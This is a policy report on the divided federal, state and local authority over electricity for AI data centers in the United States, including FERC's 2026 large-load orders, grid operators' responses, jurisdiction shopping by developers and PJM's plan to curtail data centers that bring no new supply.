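# Who decides on power for AI data centers: divided authority in the United States and its lessons for governing compute

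## How authority over a data center's electricity is divided

A data center is one or more buildings that house computer servers and the cooling and electrical equipment they need. Companies have run data centers for decades, but the ones they now build to train and run artificial intelligence models draw far more power. A 500-megawatt campus, no longer an unusual size, uses about as much electricity at full load as 400,000 average American homes.

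The scale of growth in data centers' electricity demand has upset the plans of American grid operators. In 2025, PJM Interconnection, which operates the high-voltage network across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, forecast that its peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity.

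In the United States, the decision on whether a new data center gets power is split among FERC, regional grid operators such as PJM, the state commissions that set retail rates, the local utility, and the city or county where the developer wants to build. Most of this division dates from a statute that Congress passed in 1935.

### The line Congress drew

In the early twentieth century, states and cities regulated nearly all electricity. Most utilities owned their own power plants and lines and sold "bundled" service, with one charge covering both energy and delivery. Rhode Island tried to regulate the price that a Rhode Island plant charged a Massachusetts company, which resold the power to the city of Attleboro. In 1927 the Supreme Court struck down the regulation as a burden on interstate commerce and held that Massachusetts could not regulate the sale either. The lack of state authority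 over such interstate sales became known among lawyers as the "Attleboro gap", as the Court recounted in *New York v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2002).

Congress closed the gap with the Federal Power Act, now in Title 16 of the U.S. Code. Section 201 puts the transmission of electricity in interstate commerce under federal control, along with its sale "at wholesale", meaning to a buyer who will resell it. States keep control of all other sales. Congress also gave FERC no authority over power plants, local distribution lines, or lines that carry power "consumed wholly by the transmitter".

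When a utility buys power from a plant owner to resell to a data center, FERC regulates the purchase and the state regulates the resale. The wires between the plant and the data center fall mostly under federal authority, even if both are in the same state, because electricity that enters either of the two big American grids joins a pool that constantly moves across state lines.

Two Supreme Court cases settled much of what the 1935 Federal Power Act left open. *New York v. FERC* concerned a 1996 order in which FERC required utilities to carry competitors' power on the same terms as their own. The order covered retail customers who bought energy and delivery separately ("unbundled" service), but not those who paid one bundled charge. New York State argued that the states had authority over everything retail. Enron, an energy trading company, argued that the order should have covered bundled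 customers too. The Court rejected both arguments. It held that FERC can regulate only wholesale sales, but that its authority over interstate transmission has no such limit, and that it could reasonably choose to leave bundled service to the states.

Who regulates a data center's transmission charge therefore depends on how its state has organized the electricity market. If the state lets large customers choose their supplier, the data center can take transmission service directly under a federal tariff. If the utility sells a single bundled package, the state commission controls the whole bill. FERC chose not to regulate bundled transmission but left open whether it has the authority to, so part of the boundary between federal and state control could move without a new statute.

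The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), usually known as *EPSA*, concerned payments to electricity users who agree to cut their consumption when supply is tight. Retail customers receive the payments, but grid operators make them in wholesale auctions. The Court upheld FERC's rule on how much to pay and set two limits on its authority. First, FERC may regulate only practices that "directly affect" wholesale rates. The justices reasoned that without the word "directly", FERC's power would extend to the markets for steel, fuel and labor. Second, FERC may never set the terms of a retail sale, however large the effect on wholesale prices. For example, the Court said FERC could not order every consumer to buy a certain amount of electricity.

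The majority also read the Act as leaving no "no man's land," meaning that some regulator must have jurisdiction over every practice in the electricity markets. In a footnote, however, the Court conceded that some schemes need the states to do one part and FERC another, and that such a scheme fails if either declines. Every part of a data center's power supply therefore has a regulator, but there may be no regulator that can rule on the whole.

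Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association, a wholesale supplier in the Mountain West, proposed a tariff for data centers and other very large users, with minimum levels of demand and monthly caps. FERC rejected it in 2025 because those provisions regulated retail service, which is outside FERC's authority, as the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson explains in *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*.

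### What each authority can and cannot decide

FERC sets the rates and conditions for using the interstate grid, and in 2026 it asserted exclusive authority over how grid operators and transmission owners study the effect of a large new customer on that grid. FERC cannot approve or forbid a data center, and it does not decide where anyone builds anything, apart from a conditional backstop power over certain interstate transmission lines. Congress also barred it from ordering a utility to enlarge its power plants.

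A grid operator is a non-profit body that runs a region's transmission system and power markets under rules that FERC approves. In 2016 there were seven, covering about two-thirds of the country's electricity use; elsewhere, utilities run the transmission system themselves. The operator accepts bids from power plants, cheapest first, until it has met demand, and then pays every plant the price of the last bid it accepted. To serve a 500-megawatt campus, it has to accept more expensive bids, and every wholesale buyer pays the higher price, so the campus matters even to households with no connection to it. But the operator can do only what its tariff allows, and it has no general power to choose which customers utilities may serve.

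State commissions regulate the retail sale. They decide what the data center pays, how long a contract it must sign, what deposit it must post, and which companies may sell to it. They also decide how to spread wholesale costs among households, shops and factories. They cannot change the wholesale costs themselves, because federal orders on wholesale purchases override contrary state action.

The utility is often the most important party a developer deals with. In PJM, requests to connect a new load go to the company that owns the local lines, which studies them under its own procedures. A utility usually proposes the large-load tariff that the state commission then approves or amends. In most states, however, it has a duty to serve the customers in its territory, so it can delay a project and require it to pay but cannot easily refuse it.

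States generally delegate zoning to cities and counties, so a city council or county board can stop a project at a particular site, which neither FERC nor PJM can do. This authority ends at the city or county line, and it doesn't extend to electricity rates unless the city owns the utility, in which case the same local government may both zone the land and sell the power.

### Two ways to change a federal tariff

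Since so much depends on tariffs, it matters who can rewrite them. The U.S. Code provides two routes.

Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, the utility or grid operator proposes a tariff change and gives sixty days' notice. FERC may accept the proposal, reject it, or suspend it for up to five months while it holds a hearing. If FERC has not finished by then, the new rule takes effect, and FERC can order refunds later if the rule raised a rate unfairly. The utility has to show that an increase is just and reasonable, but not that its rule is the best one available. A proposal can also take effect without a majority vote if the sixty days run out while the commissioners are split two against two or lack a quorum. A 2018 amendment treats either kind of deadlock as an order accepting the change, so that opponents can ask FERC for a rehearing and, if the deadlock persists, appeal to a court.

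Under Section 206, by contrast, FERC or a complainant must prove that the existing rule is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before FERC may replace it. No deadline forces a decision, but if FERC has not decided within 180 days, it must explain the delay and estimate when it will decide.

Section 205 lets the regulated company propose first, and section 206 gives FERC a slower power to overrule it. In practice, FERC uses section 206 to prompt companies to file section 205 proposals. Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026) reports that when FERC opened section 206 proceedings on large loads in June 2026, it urged PJM to respond with a section 205 proposal. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to produce them, and he called this a duty and not a threat.

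### Who stands partly outside FERC's reach

Most of Texas has its own grid, and wholesale power sales within it do not count as interstate commerce. Texas therefore regulates both wholesale and retail sales there, and it has written its own rules for large customers. Alaska and Hawaii are in a similar position because their power never leaves the state.

Public power is the other large exception. Section 201(f) exempts the federal government, the states, their cities and the agencies they own, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and hundreds of municipal utilities. It also exempts any electric cooperative that has federal rural-electrification financing or sells less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. Congress still applied some provisions to these bodies, including the one on reliability standards. FERC can also review their rates when those rates form part of a grid operator's tariff.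 In its 2026 order to PJM, for instance, FERC did not require Cleveland's city utility or the East Kentucky Power Cooperative to answer, but it required PJM to answer for their portions of the tariff.

A 500-megawatt data center campus running at full power would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours in a year. A cooperative without federal financing could lose its exemption by selling power to that one customer.

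### A 500-megawatt campus, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to build such a campus in a county inside PJM, in a private utility's territory, in a state that has kept bundled service. The developer plans to buy power from the utility and perhaps pay for a new gas plant nearby. The project would need these main approvals.

| What the project needs | Who grants it | What follows from a "no" |
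|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or a special permit, then building permits | City or county | The project stops at that site. The developer can redesign it, sue, or try the next county. |
| An agreement to connect and serve the campus | The utility, under a tariff the state commission approved | Flat refusals are rare. The usual bad answer is a later date or a larger deposit, and the developer can complain to the state commission. |
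| A study of the effects on the high-voltage grid | The transmission owner and PJM | The study lists the upgrades the grid needs, and the campus waits for them or starts with less power. FERC hears disputes over the federal tariff. |
| A retail rate or special contract | State commission | The parties renegotiate, or the campus takes service on the standard tariff. |
| A route for any new high-voltage line | State commission or siting board | The utility looks for another route. |
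| Recovery of that line's cost in transmission rates | FERC | The utility has to change what it charges. The campus can still connect. |
| Permits for the gas plant, and its connection to the grid | State siting and environmental agencies; PJM for the connection | The campus draws on the regional market without bringing a plant of its own. |

Only the county's refusal reliably stops a data center project, and only in that county. Most refusals by other authorities change the price or the timing.

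The table omits some questions because no body has the power to refuse a project over them. The largest is whether the region has enough power plants for the campus. FERC cannot order new plants, and the U.S. Code repeats this prohibition in section 207, even for cases where FERC finds a utility's interstate service inadequate. The state commission can make its own utility plan ahead, but the campus will draw on a pool that 13 states share. PJM sees the whole pool but has no general right to turn a customer away. When it proposed to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation, FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it considered the plan an intrusion on state jurisdiction (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

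There is also no proper review of whether local grid upgrades are needed. If the campus requires a stronger line nearby, the transmission owner plans it as a "supplemental project". Other parties may comment, and a siting board may object to the route, but PJM applies only a "do no harm" test, which checks whether the line would damage the reliability of the wider system, not whether it is worth building. Customers across the owner's whole zone then pay for the line, although a state's large-load tariff may recover some of the cost from the campus. By contrast, an applicant that requests new transmission service from PJM in its own name must pay the full cost of the minimum upgrades its request makes necessary.

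Nobody checks whether a developer has filed the same project elsewhere, and each utility sees only the requests that reach it. In its 2026 order, FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff lacked rules clear enough to deter speculative or duplicate requests. It cited with approval Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for part of the central United States, which charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 study deposit for the basic study of a large load. FERC found that such deposits would discourage speculation. They may deter a small speculator, but $110,000 is trivial beside the cost of a campus worth billions of dollars.

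### Jurisdiction shopping

A developer who faces this many authorities may try jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing or changing a project's location, structure or legal category to come under a more favorable authority. This is usually lawful. It takes at least five forms, and a rule that blocks one may not affect the others.

*Choosing among states* is the most familiar. States define large customers differently. Womble Bond Dickinson lists a Michigan tariff that applies from 100 megawatts, a Pennsylvania proposal that starts above 50, and an Oregon law that creates a separate class above 20. A 90-megawatt project would fall under the special rules in Oregon but not in Michigan. Our 500-megawatt campus exceeds all three thresholds, so its developer would compare deposits, minimum bills and exit fees instead.

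A developer can put off choosing where to build by applying to several utilities at once and taking the best offer. The abandoned requests still do harm, because planners may count them as real demand and base construction or charges on them.

Moving a planned data center across a nearby border changes which local authorities oversee it but little else. A site ten miles away may have the same fiber-optic lines, labor market and regional grid but fall under a different county or state commission.

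*Changing the legal category* of a project does not require moving it. The main example is co-location, in which the data center connects on the power plant's side of the plant's grid connection. In December 2025, FERC found the existing tariff unclear about such arrangements and ordered PJM to create separate transmission services for them, as Haskell, Snyder and colleagues describe in *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures*. The definition of a large load that FERC suggested six months later excludes co-located projects. It covers a single site of 50 megawatts or more "behind one or more points of interconnection", so a developer could not escape it simply by splitting one campus among several connections.

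*Leaving the grid* avoids the most regulation. A company that generates its own power on its own land and uses all of it faces little FERC regulation and needs no retail tariff. If a separate firm owns the generators and sells the output to the data center, state law may treat that firm as a utility, which is why New Hampshire passed an exemption for off-grid providers. The proposed federal DATA Act of 2026 would exempt new, physically isolated systems from FERC regulation. An off-grid developer loses the grid as a backup and still needs land-use approval, as well as an air permit if it burns gas.

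A developer's choice of a lightly regulated place is weak evidence by itself that it shopped for a regulator. Three conditions have to hold. First, the authorities' rules must differ in a way that helps or hurts the developer. Second, the project must have had a workable alternative, whether another site or another legal form; a campus that depends on one particular substation cannot move. Third, the difference in rules must have changed what the developer did. This condition is the hardest to establish, because developers also care about land, tax breaks, fiber connections and, above all, how soon they can get power. A developer that picks a state for its spare transmission capacity, and learns afterwards that the state's tariff is mild, has not shopped for a regulator. The best evidence comes from timing, for instance when a developer withdraws soon after a rule changes and refiles under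 a different authority.

People who study AI oversight look at data centers because the most capable models need very large numbers of specialized chips, which in turn need buildings and power connections that a government can find and, in principle, refuse to approve. Electricity regulators already deal with developers who can choose among authorities, so their experience is a practical test of how well rules on compute, the computing power behind AI, might hold up.

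## The federal attempt to set common rules for connecting data centers

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for national rules on connecting large loads to the transmission system. Local utilities had handled these connections under their own procedures. Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a deadline, but FERC, an independent commission, decides what to adopt. Wright asked for a final rule by April 30, 2026. The law firm Orrick noted in *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025) that FERC was free to add to the principles in his proposal or replace them.

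Wright cited the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards. It had found that electricity demand was growing faster than at any point in the previous two decades, and that data centers were hard to plan for because they are large and connect quickly. Wright wanted standard procedures and contracts for large loads. He also wanted planners to study a data center together with any new power plant at or near the same connection, because the two might need fewer grid upgrades than either would alone.

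### From one rule to six orders

Companies, utilities, state officials and advocacy groups responded with more than 3,500 pages of comments. On April 16, 2026, two weeks before the deadline, FERC issued an order agreeing that reform was urgent and saying it would act. It adopted no rule and encouraged grid operators to propose changes themselves.

PJM had proposed none by June 18, when FERC issued six orders under section 206, one to each grid operator it regulates. The six are PJM, Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, and the operators for California, New York and New England. Each operator had to justify its existing tariff or say how it would fix it. FERC said in its announcement that a single solution would not be the most efficient because the regions differ too much in market design,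 geography and progress. The attempt at a common rule could therefore end in six different sets of rules.

The operators had 60 days to answer, and FERC offered up to 90 more to any operator preparing its own section 205 proposal. RMI, an energy research group, calculated that an operator taking the full extension would have to file by November 15, and other parties would have to reply by December 15.

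FERC presented the orders mainly as a way to connect large customers faster. It cited "speed-to-power", the global race on artificial intelligence and the return of manufacturing, and it promised safeguards for other customers. Only one of its five categories of reform, which covers cost shifting and the disclosure of transmission costs, mainly protects those customers. The other four deal with quicker applications and studies, terms for data centers co-located with power plants, new services for customers that can cut their use, and joint studies of data centers and nearby generators. FERC asked each operator only for a report, within 30 days, on whether its region would have enough power plants for all the new demand.

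FERC also wanted to leave existing deals alone. It told PJM to give developers time to finish agreements that were close to completion when PJM filed its new rules. This gave developers a reason to get their contracts nearly done before November 2026.

### Why FERC claimed the study

FERC began its legal argument in the order to PJM with the buyer of transmission service, whom PJM's tariff calls an "eligible customer". This is usually the utility or other supplier that serves the data center, but the data center itself can be the eligible customer where a state lets large users buy delivery separately. Under *New York v. FERC*, FERC regulates the service in both cases.

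Before anyone can provide the service, PJM or the company that owns the lines must study whether the grid can carry the extra power and what new equipment it would need. FERC calls this equipment "network upgrades". The owner adds their cost to the total it recovers through transmission rates. Rates therefore rise more if the study finds that a data center needs a new line than if it finds a cheaper solution.

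This link between the study and the rates satisfies the "directly affect" test from the *EPSA* case. FERC concluded that it has exclusive authority over the study process and can require PJM to describe that process in its tariff. That finding was firm, but FERC's criticisms of PJM's existing tariff were preliminary.

The federal claim also covers data centers that never apply for transmission service themselves. FERC included cases where a utility adds a data center to the growth it reports for its existing network service. For the 500-megawatt campus in a state with bundled service, the state commission would still set the bill, but the grid study would follow federal rules.

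FERC confirmed that the states keep control of retail terms, of who may sell to a large load, and of siting and construction.

FERC did not decide whether it could regulate the physical connection of a data center that buys power at retail, including the terms on which a utility agrees to connect it. It wrote that it "need not comprehensively address" its authority over other aspects of adding large loads. FERC has regulated the connection of power plants to the transmission grid since the early 2000s, and it has also regulated the connection of some wholesale buyers. Wright had asked for standard connection procedures and agreements, but FERC's answer covered the study that comes before the connection.

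### Size thresholds, deposits and duplicate requests

The 50-megawatt definition that FERC suggested to PJM covers only new commercial or industrial customers that connect above 69 kilovolts. FERC left PJM free to propose a different definition. Commenters had suggested fairly similar thresholds. New Mexico's commission proposed 50 megawatts, the Michigan utility DTE recommended between 50 and 100, and the Illinois attorney general supported 20 or 50.

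Any threshold gives developers an incentive to stay just below it. A developer could plan a 49-megawatt data center, build two on separate sites, or connect at a voltage too low to meet the definition. SPP's tariff partly closes the voltage loophole by also counting loads of 10 megawatts or more as large if they connect at 69 kilovolts or below. A 30-megawatt data center on a 69-kilovolt line is therefore a large load in SPP but would not be one under FERC's suggested definition.

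FERC wanted the study to take no more than 60 to 90 days and to end with a report on the necessary upgrades, their estimated cost and the time to build them. Planners would also have to consider equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines, and explain any decision to build conventional upgrades instead. Utilities can often install this equipment within one to three years.

FERC suggested a non-refundable application fee to keep out speculative projects, followed by commitments that grow at each phase of the study. These could be payments or evidence of progress on the project. SPP, for example, adds $200,000 to its basic fee and deposit if a project needs a detailed study of fast electrical disturbances.

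A proposed cost recovery agreement would put far more money at risk. The eligible customer would promise a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's costs, based on the megawatts it had requested, and post security for it. It would owe the minimum even if the data center came in smaller than planned or never opened. A developer can afford several application fees at once, but if it backed out of most of its sites after the utilities there had signed such agreements, those utilities would owe the minimum for each abandoned site. They would presumably pass that risk on to the developer in their own contracts.

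FERC also asked why PJM's tariff should not require applicants to disclose any "substantially similar" request pending for the same large customer. This requirement would be the first direct federal measure against duplicate requests. FERC pointed to a similar proposal from the Texas grid operator. Duplicates are common, and CEBA, a trade group for corporate electricity buyers, told FERC that developers file several requests to learn what each site would cost and how soon it could have power, and then withdraw late. Until they withdraw, their requests inflate forecasts. ComEd, a utility in northern Illinois, included 11 gigawatts of expected new demand by 2040 in its latest request to PJM, 6 gigawatts more than it had submitted a year earlier. Planners cannot easily tell how much of such an increase is real.

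Disclosure would help, but a developer could get around it in several ways. The eligible customer makes the request, and a utility may not know what its prospective customer has told other utilities. A developer can set up a separate company for each site. Two rival developers may also be seeking power for buildings they hope to rent to the same AI company, so one future campus appears in the records under two names. PJM would have little to check the disclosures against. It has no queue for loads and learns about them from the utilities that serve them, according to *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026). The proposed duty is also only to disclose, so a developer that reported three requests for one campus could keep all three.

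### Federal rule or state authority

The technology companies that wanted a federal rule mostly cited delays. Oracle told FERC that getting enough power is one of the most significant and widespread causes of delay when it chooses sites in the United States. Microsoft and the power company Vistra complained about study timelines, and Vistra added that PJM has no defined process for connecting large loads. Google asked for nationwide rules that would let a new power plant close to a data center connect faster. The developer Eolian said that a generation project in PJM fell through because a study called for costly upgrades. According to Eolian, the study did so because it ignored expected nearby demand that the project could have served.

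Delay alone does not justify action by FERC, since state commissions can set deadlines too. States have a harder time answering the argument about costs, which comes largely from small utilities. Municipal utilities and cooperatives buy transmission service at wholesale and share the cost of the grid with the utilities that are adding data centers. A state's large-load tariff can make a data center pay its own utility, but it may not require that money to go toward the shared transmission costs. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, argued that state tariffs do not protect other wholesale customers if an expected data center never arrives. It also told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in one Virginia utility's zone, driven mostly by data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

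Kansas's state commission made a similar concession. Its rate plan protects retail customers from the costs of large loads by requiring those loads to make minimum payments toward transmission. The commission told FERC that the plan cannot help if planners expand the regional grid for large loads that never materialize, because existing customers would then pay for the expansion.

The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents the state commissions, defends state authority over connecting data centers. Utilities have always connected their own retail customers under state supervision, and Congress reserved retail service to the states. The federal precedents for regulating connections involve power plants and wholesale buyers, and a data center that buys power for its own use is neither. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected the association's challenge to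 FERC's standard terms for connecting power plants, but that case was about companies that put power onto the grid to sell it.

The states also argue that they are already dealing with the problem, and in April 2026 the association sent FERC an account of what its members had done about large loads. A state commission can combine minimum bills, deposits and exit fees with its oversight of the utility's plans, while FERC controls only the transmission part. Even some grid operators were uneasy about a larger federal role. PJM (2025) asked FERC to gather more information before ordering operators to set up queues for large loads, and said it would be "a significant development" if local utilities no longer ran the connection process. NYISO (2025), the New York operator, cited the rejected Tri-State tariff and asked FERC to clarify how far its jurisdiction extended.

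Consumer advocates cared more about who would pay than about which government acted. The Illinois attorney general and the Missouri commission worried that ordinary retail customers would subsidize upgrades for data centers. FERC replied that it shared the concern but could act only on transmission rates, so protecting households falls to the states. This is a good argument for state authority if the states have the information they need. Ohio's consumer advocate argued that the public has a right to know which companies request large connections and how the costs could reach customers' bills. At a joint meeting with FERC in February 2026, Iowa's commission chair said that a state that cannot see what is driving transmission costs "can't assign the cost to the causer".

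FERC responded by proposing a searchable public database of planned upgrades for large loads, with cost estimates and the total demand proposed in each zone. It would cover the local projects for which PJM's existing review is weakest. The database would give the states something they had asked for and take nothing from them. FERC was less accommodating about contracts. It found that when a data center guarantees payments toward a transmission owner's costs, the owner should file the agreement with FERC, even if state law required the agreement. FERC said it did not intend to override state measures to protect retail customers.

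The two sides are not far apart on costs, because a federal rule that fully compensates wholesale customers and requires that the states see the figures can meet most of the state commissions' complaints. They disagree more deeply about connection. A federal study might find that the grid can serve a campus while the state commission wants to delay the campus until the utility has enough power plants. FERC has not said whose decision would prevail, but its October ruling on PJM's curtailment plan, which Howland reported, held a grid operator to the same limit as FERC itself.

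### What the grid operators proposed in November

Most of the operators' answers arrived in mid-November. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) covered five sets of reforms. An investment newsletter, Gayed's *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (2026), counted six filings between November 13 and 19. Some reforms had come earlier, and others will come later. The law firm Day Pitney noted that New York's operator aimed to file further planning and market reforms around March 2027.

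On study time, PJM proposed the largest change to its own practice. It would study data centers and power plants in one process and cut the expected time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Applicants would get early results quickly and then have to meet stricter requirements sooner. A year is still at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days that FERC considered reasonable. PJM can argue that its study does more, because the upgrades a data center needs depend on which power plants are connecting nearby. But Miller (2026), CEBA's director of transmission policy, expects the combined queue to slow both new generation and new customers, as he writes in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*.

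SPP already has a 90-day process for large loads. MISO proposed a 120-day track in the autumn, but only for loads above 200 megawatts that come with new generation in the same zone (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). New England's operator would begin its new application and study process on June 1, 2027.

Flexibility means letting a customer connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain. New England's operator would offer a "non-firm" service and cut some or all of those customers' power once wholesale prices passed $250 per megawatt-hour, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). SPP won approval in June for an interruptible service that a large load can use for up to seven years while it waits for new power plants or lines. The time limit is meant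 to push the customer toward permanent supply. PJM would offer an interim service until it finishes the necessary upgrades, along with services for customers that can permanently limit their use. Before these filings, only a few operators had seriously adopted such arrangements, and *Large Load Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, named SPP and PJM as the likely models for the rest.

The operators also differ on what a data center gains by bringing its own power. MISO requires new generation for its fast track, and because its zones generally follow state lines, the plant and the data center would usually have to be in the same state. SPP offers a quick connection to generators that serve only a large load no more than two substations away. PJM's plan would include such pairs in its combined study. Howland (2026) reported in *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO’s large load-generation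 study plan* that opponents say MISO's version lacks protections for ratepayers and favors utilities that own both power plants and lines over independent generators. Such a utility can supply the matching plant itself, so it can offer a developer the fast track without a partner.

To make costs transparent, PJM would show states which upgrades data centers are causing, so that the states can bill those customers. New England's operator described its plan as a way to avoid shifting costs to consumers. It would charge a $50,000 application fee and a $150,000 study deposit, which together are nearly twice SPP's basic charge.

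The regions may end up agreeing more on definitions than on anything else. New England's operator also starts at 50 megawatts, though it counts connections above 60 kilovolts, which includes the 69-kilovolt lines that FERC's version leaves out. MISO uses 50 megawatts too, and has a separate category of "computational loads" with at least 25 megawatts of computing equipment, so that it can apply some reliability rules specifically to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). For a developer comparing regions, the difference between a 90-day study and a one-year study matters much more than the differences in thresholds or fees. If FERC approves the plans roughly as filed, developers will still choose between grid operators mainly by how long they have to wait for power.

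As of early December 2026, FERC had not ruled on the November proposals. PJM asked for a 60-day comment period and a decision within 120 days, which would be mid-March 2027. In November, FERC approved changes to speed up MISO's existing queue for power plants, where about 125 gigawatts of generation and storage faced delay, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*. That decision dealt with power supply and did not settle the rules for large customers.

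### Regions without a grid operator

The June orders bind only the six grid operators and the transmission owners in their regions. Most of the Southeast and much of the West outside California have no grid operator, and, as RMI points out, FERC merely encouraged the utilities there to respond. In Georgia or Arizona, the local utility still studies a data center's connection under its own procedures.

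FERC's legal reasoning does not require this gap. A private utility in Georgia also carries power in interstate commerce, and its studies also affect federal transmission rates. FERC could open section 206 cases against such utilities one at a time or return to the national rule that Wright proposed. Neither would cover most of Texas, and public power agencies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority would remain largely exempt.

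Developers may have reason to choose either the places FERC covered or those it left out. A published deadline and a standard contract are useful, and some developers lobbied for them. But a utility that owns the power plants and the lines and deals with a single state commission may be able to promise a date sooner than a regional operator with a one-year study. A developer that wants both offers can file in Virginia and in Georgia. Even if PJM adopted the disclosure duty, and the developer's supplier reported the Georgia request to PJM, no federal rule would require anyone to tell the Georgia utility about the Virginia one.

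## PJM's plan to cut off data centers that bring no new power

PJM's larger problem is a shortage of power plants, which faster grid studies will not solve. PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centers in the world. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. Owners have retired about 15 gigawatts of power plants since 2022, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, and new plants have not kept pace with demand.

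The shortage is clearest in PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in a future year. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), PJM is supposed to run each auction three years ahead and buy enough to meet a statistical standard for how often supply may fall short. In December 2025, it bought 134,479 megawatts for the year beginning June 2027, which was 6,623 megawatts below its target. The next auction, in July 2026, fell 6,831 megawatts short even though the price reached the $325 per megawatt-day cap that FERC had approved. PJM will therefore start those years with a smaller reserve than its own standard requires, so a heat wave or cold snap is more likely to force it to cut off customers.

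In August 2026, PJM accepted 715 proposed power projects for study, with a combined capacity of about 201 gigawatts. Projects totaling 51 gigawatts already had signed connection agreements, but PJM said that many of those were not going ahead or were waiting for state permits and equipment. In June, FERC approved a fast track for up to ten projects a year through 2027. Each must supply at least 250 megawatts and have a state's commitment to speed up siting. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, objected that ten a year was too few.

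### A request for the right to refuse

Nobody could make a data center wait for supply to catch up, because the local utility had a duty to serve it and the grid study covered only the power lines. In states such as Pennsylvania and Maryland, where customers choose their electricity suppliers, the local utility owns few or no power plants, so the state commission has little direct control over supply.

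On November 25, 2025, Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, asked FERC to rule that PJM may refuse transmission service to large loads that it cannot serve reliably. The monitor had already proposed a queue in which data centers would wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. PJM's board chose instead to let them connect and curtail those that brought no new supply. The monitor argued that PJM owes every customer reliable service, and that connecting data centers without enough supply would make service worse for everyone else.

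The complaint divided people who agreed about the shortage, as RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) recounts. Consumer advocates from five states supported the monitor, saying PJM's review of connection requests was close to a rubber stamp if PJM could never refuse one. New Jersey's utility commission argued that states could not handle the problem alone because the costs and outage risks cross state lines. Shapiro agreed that PJM had no way to slow the growth in demand, but he opposed rationing connections. He wanted PJM to add supply faster and give data centers a reason to accept cuts to their power. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club said the request was vague and would intrude on state authority. Plant owners, utilities and data center companies objected that the monitor had not shown that PJM was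 breaking any reliability standard.

FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026, finding that the monitor had not met the burden of proof that section 206 puts on a complainant. National reliability standards require PJM to calculate how much capacity it needs and identify any shortfall, but not to fix it. FERC added that its denial did not judge how serious the problem was, and that it expected PJM to propose both an emergency purchase of supply and a plan for curtailing large loads. The ruling did not settle whether PJM could gain a right to refuse by proposing one under section 205.

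### What the governors wanted and what PJM proposed

On January 16, 2026, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states issued a joint Statement of Principles. They asked PJM to hold an emergency power auction and speed up construction of reliable generation, according to the Department of Energy press release *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). The statement had no legal force, and PJM could act on it only by changing its tariff with FERC's approval. E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking* reported that utilities and others in the industry doubted such an auction was feasible.

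PJM filed its plan for the emergency purchase on July 31. Under the plan, PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years with new power plants, storage projects and customers able to reduce their demand. The initial target was 6,831 megawatts, equal to the shortfall in the latest auction, and PJM would subtract any new supply that data centers had arranged for themselves. PJM capped the average cost at $555 per megawatt-day, about 70 percent above the price in its regular auction. Buying the full target at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

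PJM would divide that cost among the utilities and other suppliers that serve retail customers, and each state would decide how much of its share data centers should pay. PJM said the plan's success depended on the states protecting their retail customers from cost shifting (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

Two weeks later, on August 13, PJM filed its curtailment plan, called the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. In a July report to FERC, PJM (2026) had presented the idea as a way to keep the grid reliable while connecting every large load. The plan would apply to large loads that began service after June 1, 2027. PJM defined these as customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one electrical site, including some affiliated facilities within a mile. This would make it harder for developers to avoid the rule by splitting a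 campus into smaller neighboring projects.

A new data center could avoid the risk of curtailment by bringing its own new supply, either by building a plant or by signing contracts with several. One plant could also serve several data centers, as long as nobody counted the same megawatts twice. The owner of the supply generally had to offer it in PJM's capacity auctions for ten consecutive years and accept whatever price the auction set. If the developer of a 500-megawatt campus secured 300 megawatts of qualifying capacity, roughly 200 megawatts of its demand would remain subject to cuts.

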